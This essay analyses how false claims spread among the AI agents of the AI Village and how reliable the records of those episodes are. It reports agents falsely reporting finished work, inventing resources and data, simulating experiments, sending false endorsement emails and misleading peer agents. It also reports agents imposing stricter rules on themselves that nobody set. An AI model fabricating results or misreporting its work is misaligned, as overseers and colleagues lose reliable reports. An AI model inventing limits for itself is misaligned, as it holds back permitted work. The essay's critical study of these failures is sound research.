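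The illustration also treats a file as either clean or wrong, but many corrections leave both the error and its correction in the file. Tekofsky imagines an agent that has recorded 37 interface errors and then, after another misclick, hears from the staff that the interface is fine. It adds one line saying so to a file with 38 entries that say otherwise. If the agent gives each entry equal weight when it shortens the file, the correction may disappear. To prevent this, the agent would have to mark the old entries as mistakes, much as Opus 4.6 went through the handbook.

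### What the staff changed

The most drastic measure was retiring o3, which last worked on 28 November 2025. In her review of that year, Tekofsky writes that the staff removed it "after months of repeatedly spreading hallucinated information". She also reports that GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, had not invented resources such as a phone or a budget.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that removing o3 made the other agents more accurate. The staff were adding newer models at the same time, and those may invent less. Other agents also misled the group after o3 was removed. In August 2026, *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* named DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent with the highest detected rate of duping others. The post describes Claude Sonnet 4.6 refusing to go along when DeepSeek tried to impose a made-up performance measure on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also describes Claude Opus 4.7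 instantly accepting an inadequate plan from GPT-5.5. It says that pushback like Sonnet's is hard to predict.

Retiring an agent also doesn't correct its false beliefs. o3's final memory file lists preserving "proof of multi-container divergence" as part of its mission, which refers to the belief that the agents lived in different realities. Retired agents can return with their memories intact, so if o3 returned, it would have that belief in its prompt.

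The rule against unsolicited messages came that winter, after both the false Heifer emails and a round of unwanted thank-you notes. One of the notes, which Willison reproduces, praised the programmer Rob Pike for work such as co-inventing the text-encoding standard UTF-8. People objected to such notes because they were unsolicited, not because they were false. Similarly, under the later approval system, staff approve a message if it offers substantial value to the recipient, according to Binksmith. A reviewer may well notice a false endorsement, but the stated test does not include checking facts.

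These rules probably reduced the number of strangers who received false claims, though the staff have published no before-and-after figures. They would not stop agents from misleading each other. They also led some newer models to make up stricter rules of their own. One GPT-5.6 agent, Luna, filled its memory with reminders not to bother anyone, although its goal was to contact other AI agents, which required no approval.

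By mid-June 2026, the staff had added an instruction for Gemini models to look up a button's exact position before clicking on it. This addressed the misclicks that had started Gemini 2.5 Pro's bug reports, not the reports themselves. Gemini was still misclicking at the end of the month.

The history search tool should have been the best protection against false memories of what somebody said in the chat. Kozobarich found that the agents made little practical use of it. Some preferred to build their own archives. Opus 4.6 created a "memory palace" of 44,363 rooms to document events and conversations, but the staff found many of its memories distorted or missing. The search tool had been available for at least two months when Opus 4.5 concluded, in August 2026, that an impostor had written its messages.

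## How far can these episodes be trusted and generalised?

Tekofsky calls the events in the Village "existence proofs", a term from mathematics for arguments that show something exists but not how common it is. She warns that another run of the same goal, or a different setup, could turn out completely differently.

One agent's mention of a mailing list sent four models from three leading companies searching for days, so we know this can happen. People who want to put groups of agents to work also need to know how often it happens, what causes it and which models are most prone to it, but the Village is much weaker evidence on those points.

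A looser setting also has advantages. Kozobarich cites researchers who argue for studying agents over long periods in rich environments, because this is closer to how agents will work in real workplaces. In the Village, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created an empty file for a list that did not exist, which a multiple-choice test would not have led it to do.

### One copy of each model

The Village runs one copy of each model, with one memory file, so when two agents behave differently, the cause may be the models or the notes they have built up. In *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, an interview from early 2026, Tekofsky calls the effects of those notes "history traces". For example, GPT-5.1 seemed unusually concerned with ethics and made up ethical rules for itself, but she thinks it may just have fallen into that role in the Village. She also says that small accidents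 can grow into bigger problems because the agents don't necessarily get good feedback when they go wrong.

The staff can partly get around this problem with side villages, where agents start with empty memories. In one of these, o3 made up a Twitter name and password. Given the same request, all the Claude models declined, citing ethics or an obstacle such as a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots), while GPT-5 kept trying. This is better evidence of a difference between models than most of what happens in the main Village, because no agent had a past to influence it. But it didn't test whether agents believe what others invent.

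Having only one Village also makes it easy to overcount examples. The four agents that searched for the 93 contacts were reading each other's messages, so for most statistical purposes their search is a single observation of models believing a false claim, rather than four independent ones.

### Changing goals, prompts and staff

Between April and December 2025, 19 models worked on 16 goals that lasted 20 to 80 hours each. A goal affects what an agent might make up. The Claude models had many chances to invent endorsements when they emailed charities, but would have had few in a chess tournament.

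Even when agents worked on the same goal, they had unequal chances to go wrong. GPT-5 sent seven emails in the two outreach campaigns, and Tekofsky thinks it might plausibly have gone as far as the Claude models if it had sent dozens. A ranking of the models by number of false emails would therefore partly reflect how many emails each one sent.

Early agents often play-acted, so the staff also updated the prompt to tell them to really do things and not pretend. Tekofsky says in the interview that this helped but did not end the habit, giving the mahjong game as an example. If agents later made fewer false reports of finished work, the new instruction could be as responsible as the newer models. The dataset's changelog should show when the staff added the instruction, so a researcher could compare the same agents before and after.

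Staff interventions make it hard to tell how long errors last. Binksmith's message probably ended the search for the contact list, so four days is a minimum for how long the agents would have searched without him. An agent that gives up a claim after a staff message may also have obeyed without changing its mind. Tekofsky recalls that when she gave the agents an instruction while they were all busy with something else, all ten told her it was a great idea and switched to it at once.

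### How good are the records?

The timeline's pages are useful for finding an event, but they are poor evidence that it happened as described. The models that write the pages can repeat an agent's false report, as happened with Claude Opus 4's claim that it had finished 50 tests.

The pages also change. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!*, about a goal from January 2026, begins with "So far" because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote it while the agents were still working. AI Digest updates its profiles of the agents, so readers who consult the same profile a month apart may find different accounts of the same event.

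People's accounts can also change over time. In her November 2025 essay, Tekofsky described two rejections from Heifer and identified Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent that misread one of them. In the interview a few months later, she remembered one rejection, in which the charity said it had reviewed the tool. She thought one of the Opus models had misread it, but said she would have to check.

If Heifer did write that it had reviewed the tool, Sonnet 4.5 was right about the review, and the exaggeration started one step later. The essay is the better source because Tekofsky wrote it within a month of the emails and quoted from the agents' messages and reasoning. Heifer's emails would settle the question.

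Summaries of the agents' reasoning are less reliable than their messages. During one competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro congratulated the agents ahead of it, but in its published reasoning DeepSeek-V3.2 and Sonnet 4.5 were "smug bastards". Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a second model writes the published reasoning. They believe they have seen that model's leaked instructions, which told it to write as if it were doing the thinking itself.

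If they are right, the summarizer can add a motive as well as leave one out. The staff searched 109,000 summaries for deliberate fabrication and found 64 cases, but in some of these the intention may have come from the summarizer's wording. The two observers noticed the odd style only in the Gemini models, so the problem may be smaller for the others.

The strongest accounts quote dated messages or memory files, as the reconstruction of Claude Opus 4.5's blog comment does. The accounts of Sonnet 4.5's denied confession and the staff's supposed two months of silence depend on observers' descriptions, with few or no quotations.

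### The missing denominator

AI Digest publishes its monthly highlights under the subtitle "The best threads of the month". Staff and observers write about events that were strange, funny or harmful, and are unlikely to write about an agent that gets a filename wrong and is corrected two minutes later.

The published episodes are not enough to work out what share of false claims spread. That would also require the total number of false claims the agents made, including those that others ignored or corrected at once. Suppose ten false claims spread widely in the 123,000 chat messages in AI Digest's dataset. If one message in 100 contained a false claim, there were about 1,230 false claims, and fewer than 1% spread. If one message in 2,500 did, there were about 49, and a fifth of them spread.

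The selection can also make the agents look better than they are. If every agent believed a false claim and no person noticed, the claim would not appear in any post. It would also be left out of estimates of how long errors last, because only errors that somebody exposed have a known end.

AI Digest's *The AI Village in Numbers*, from September 2025, counts each model's messages and words. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the most of both, which gave it more chances to mislead the others. But the number of messages is only a rough substitute for the number of claims, because a message may contain just "Great idea" or report ten finished tasks.

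### Do newer models do better?

In a review of 2025, Tekofsky argues that newer models improved on older ones. GPT-5.2 had not invented a phone or a budget, as o3 had, or abandoned its goals for spreadsheets. Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks without expressing despair, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had. Claude Opus 4.5 worked nearly twice as fast as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It played 15 chess matches and made 18 exhibits for a digital museum, while Sonnet managed 8 of each.

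Most of this isn't about truthfulness, since an agent can finish more chess matches and still misreport the results. Gemini 3 Pro was calmer than its predecessor, but it still made up explanations for problems with its computer. When its buttons responded slowly during the chess tournament, it concluded that a tired human was pressing them. It used a tool for requesting human help to ask somebody to have a cup of coffee, then went back to the tournament believing its computer was now faster.

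The comparison between GPT-5.2 and o3 is more relevant, but GPT-5.2 had little time to go wrong. OpenAI released it on 11 December 2025, less than eight weeks before Tekofsky published her review, whereas o3 had been in the Village for about seven months. In that time, o3 is known to have made up one thing that occupied the whole group for days, the contact list. If GPT-5.2 had been equally likely to do this, there would still have been a nearly 80% chance of it not happening in those eight weeks.

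Its clean record on smaller inventions means more, because o3 often made up stand-in data. But the goals that winter included the chess tournament and the museum, which gave agents less reason to imagine having a phone or a budget than the venue search did.

Agents that invent fewer false claims may still accept those made by others. In January 2026 the agents held an election for village leader, which DeepSeek-V3.2 won after a three-way tie and a runoff. Some agents reasoned that it made sense to vote for DeepSeek because it already had the most votes. No false claim was involved, but they treated other agents' choices as a reason to vote the same way.

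The saboteur game in March is stronger evidence. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the Village at the time, and Tekofsky reports that the vote to expel GPT-5 over DeepSeek's imaginary egg message was unanimous. GPT-5.2 may have been less likely than o3 to make something up, but it still accepted something another agent had made up.

By the summer, agents were challenging each other more visibly. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected DeepSeek's made-up performance measure, and the group noticed Gemini 3.5 Flash's fabrications. The agents that noticed deserve credit, but Gemini 3.5 Flash was one of the newer models and still fabricated.

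The larger group may explain some of this. Suppose each agent that reads a false claim has a 5% chance of checking it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one checks is about 14% with three other agents and about 74% with 26, even though each agent is equally careful in both cases. More agents could also believe the claim before anyone checks, so a larger group isn't necessarily safer.

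Newer agents seem to invent resources less often than o3 did. The evidence that they are harder to mislead is much weaker, because it consists of a few refusals and a few failures on different tasks.

### DeepSeek-V3.2's influence

DeepSeek-V3.2 fits poorly with the claim that models improved during 2025. It joined in the last months of that year, so it belongs to the group that Tekofsky judged more truthful. Yet in August 2026 the staff said it had the highest detected rate of duping others of any agent. The detected rate depends partly on how much an agent writes and how closely people check it, so the ranking may not reflect the true rates.

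Many of DeepSeek's errors involved numbers. From July to November 2026, its goal was to build relationships with agents outside the Village, and it awarded itself points for them. It once reported a relationship quality of "84.25 points (210.625% enhanced)". GPT-5.1, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna repeatedly warned it about scoring relationships, according to AI Digest's profile of DeepSeek. It apologized but continued to score them.

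DeepSeek also reported posting seven technical comments on GitHub and receiving a reply from a project maintainer. Claude Opus 4.8 checked and found that nothing had been posted. DeepSeek then cut its score from 98 to about 30. The Stochastic Parrot's *An AI Agent's Outreach Score Went From 35 to 98* (2026) also covers a conflict between DeepSeek's score and its logs, but a machine runs that outlet and may have relied on the same records.

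The seven comments were falsely reported as complete, but another agent caught this, and the profile doesn't mention anyone believing the report. DeepSeek's work for Kimi K2.6 had more potential to mislead. DeepSeek ran experiments on Kimi's behalf but later admitted that it had only simulated some of them because it couldn't access the models it was supposed to test. If Kimi used the simulated results before the admission, it was working from invented data, but the profile doesn't establish whether it did.

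Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the profile of DeepSeek, so one company's model is judging another's, and several of the agents it describes catching DeepSeek's errors are also Claude models. AI Digest marks the profile as possibly inaccurate. The profile does credit DeepSeek with correctly checking some of Claude Opus 5's mathematical results. DeepSeek kept a public log of its own corrections, with a timestamp and a link for each, so a researcher could check part of the profile against it.

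AI Digest lists a 2026 post called *Persuasion in the AI Village*, about DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the subtitle "Numbermaxxing, patternmaxxing and evangelizing". The suffix "-maxxing" is internet slang for taking something to an extreme. The three terms may refer, in order, to DeepSeek's scores, its discovery of a hidden message in GPT-5's code, and Gemini's manifestos about a hostile environment, but this is a guess. The subtitle also doesn't show how often either agent convinced anyone.

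An agent's success at misleading others also depends on who is listening. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Aiello, 2026) paired seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and measured how far one exchange with a dissenting peer changed each model's decision. The listener's susceptibility mattered more than the speaker's persuasiveness, and a model's size did not reliably predict either. DeepSeek's rate of duping others may therefore partly reflect how susceptible its colleagues were.

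### The data and the missing study

Researchers can apply for the Village dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. The staff review each request by hand. Applicants describe what they want to do and agree to cite AI Digest, to tell it about any publications, not to try to identify individuals, and not to train AI systems on the data without written permission. AI Digest offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for exploring the data and writing up the findings.

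To measure how often false claims spread, a researcher could start with a random sample of chat messages, covering every model and period, instead of the famous episodes. Two people would mark each statement that the records can confirm or refute, such as "I sent the email", and check it against the screenshots from that time. They would do this before seeing how other agents responded, so that knowing whether a claim spread couldn't influence their judgment.

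They would then follow each claim through the chat and the memory files. For every agent that had the message in its prompt, they would note whether it repeated the claim, wrote it down, acted on it, questioned it or ignored it. The propagation rate would be the share of these agents that repeated the claim, wrote it down as fact or acted on it. If nobody ever corrected a claim, the researchers would keep it in the analysis and note how long it had lasted by the end of the data.

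The study should follow true claims too. If agents passed on 40% of false claims and 90% of true ones, they would be showing some judgment, but if both rates were 40%, they would not be telling true claims from false ones at all.

The sample would have to be fairly large. If 5% of the statements were false, checking 2,000 of them would yield about 100 false claims. If 20 of those spread, the true rate of spread would probably be between about 12% and 28%, and the range would be wider if several claims came from the same episode. That would be enough for a first estimate but not for comparing individual models, because with 27 agents, each would have made only about four of the false claims on average.

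The existing records can't settle questions of cause as well as repeated experiments could. Researchers in the MATS program can run their own versions of the Village on the project's computing budget if the staff approve. One suggested experiment would test whether a weaker agent can corrupt a stronger one, and its design must not be adversarial toward the agents. A study that fed agents lies might break a similar rule. Researchers could instead give one agent an out-of-date file, so that it makes an honest mistake that the others could believe.

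The startup Emergence recently ran a similar but harsher experiment in simulated towns, most of which ran on a single model. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that agents accepted false information from one another without checking it. In one test, the researchers knew exactly when the false claim began because they had shown all the agents a forged memo. According to Inc. Russia, no town checked the memo before acting on it. Agents in the DeepSeek town published a denial after 2 hours and 45 minutes, while those in the Claude town took two days.

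That order is the reverse of what DeepSeek-V3.2's reputation in the Village would suggest, although the towns used different versions of the models. There was only one town with each model alone, so the gap could also be due to chance. Running several towns per model would show whether DeepSeek and Claude differ more than two runs of the same model do.
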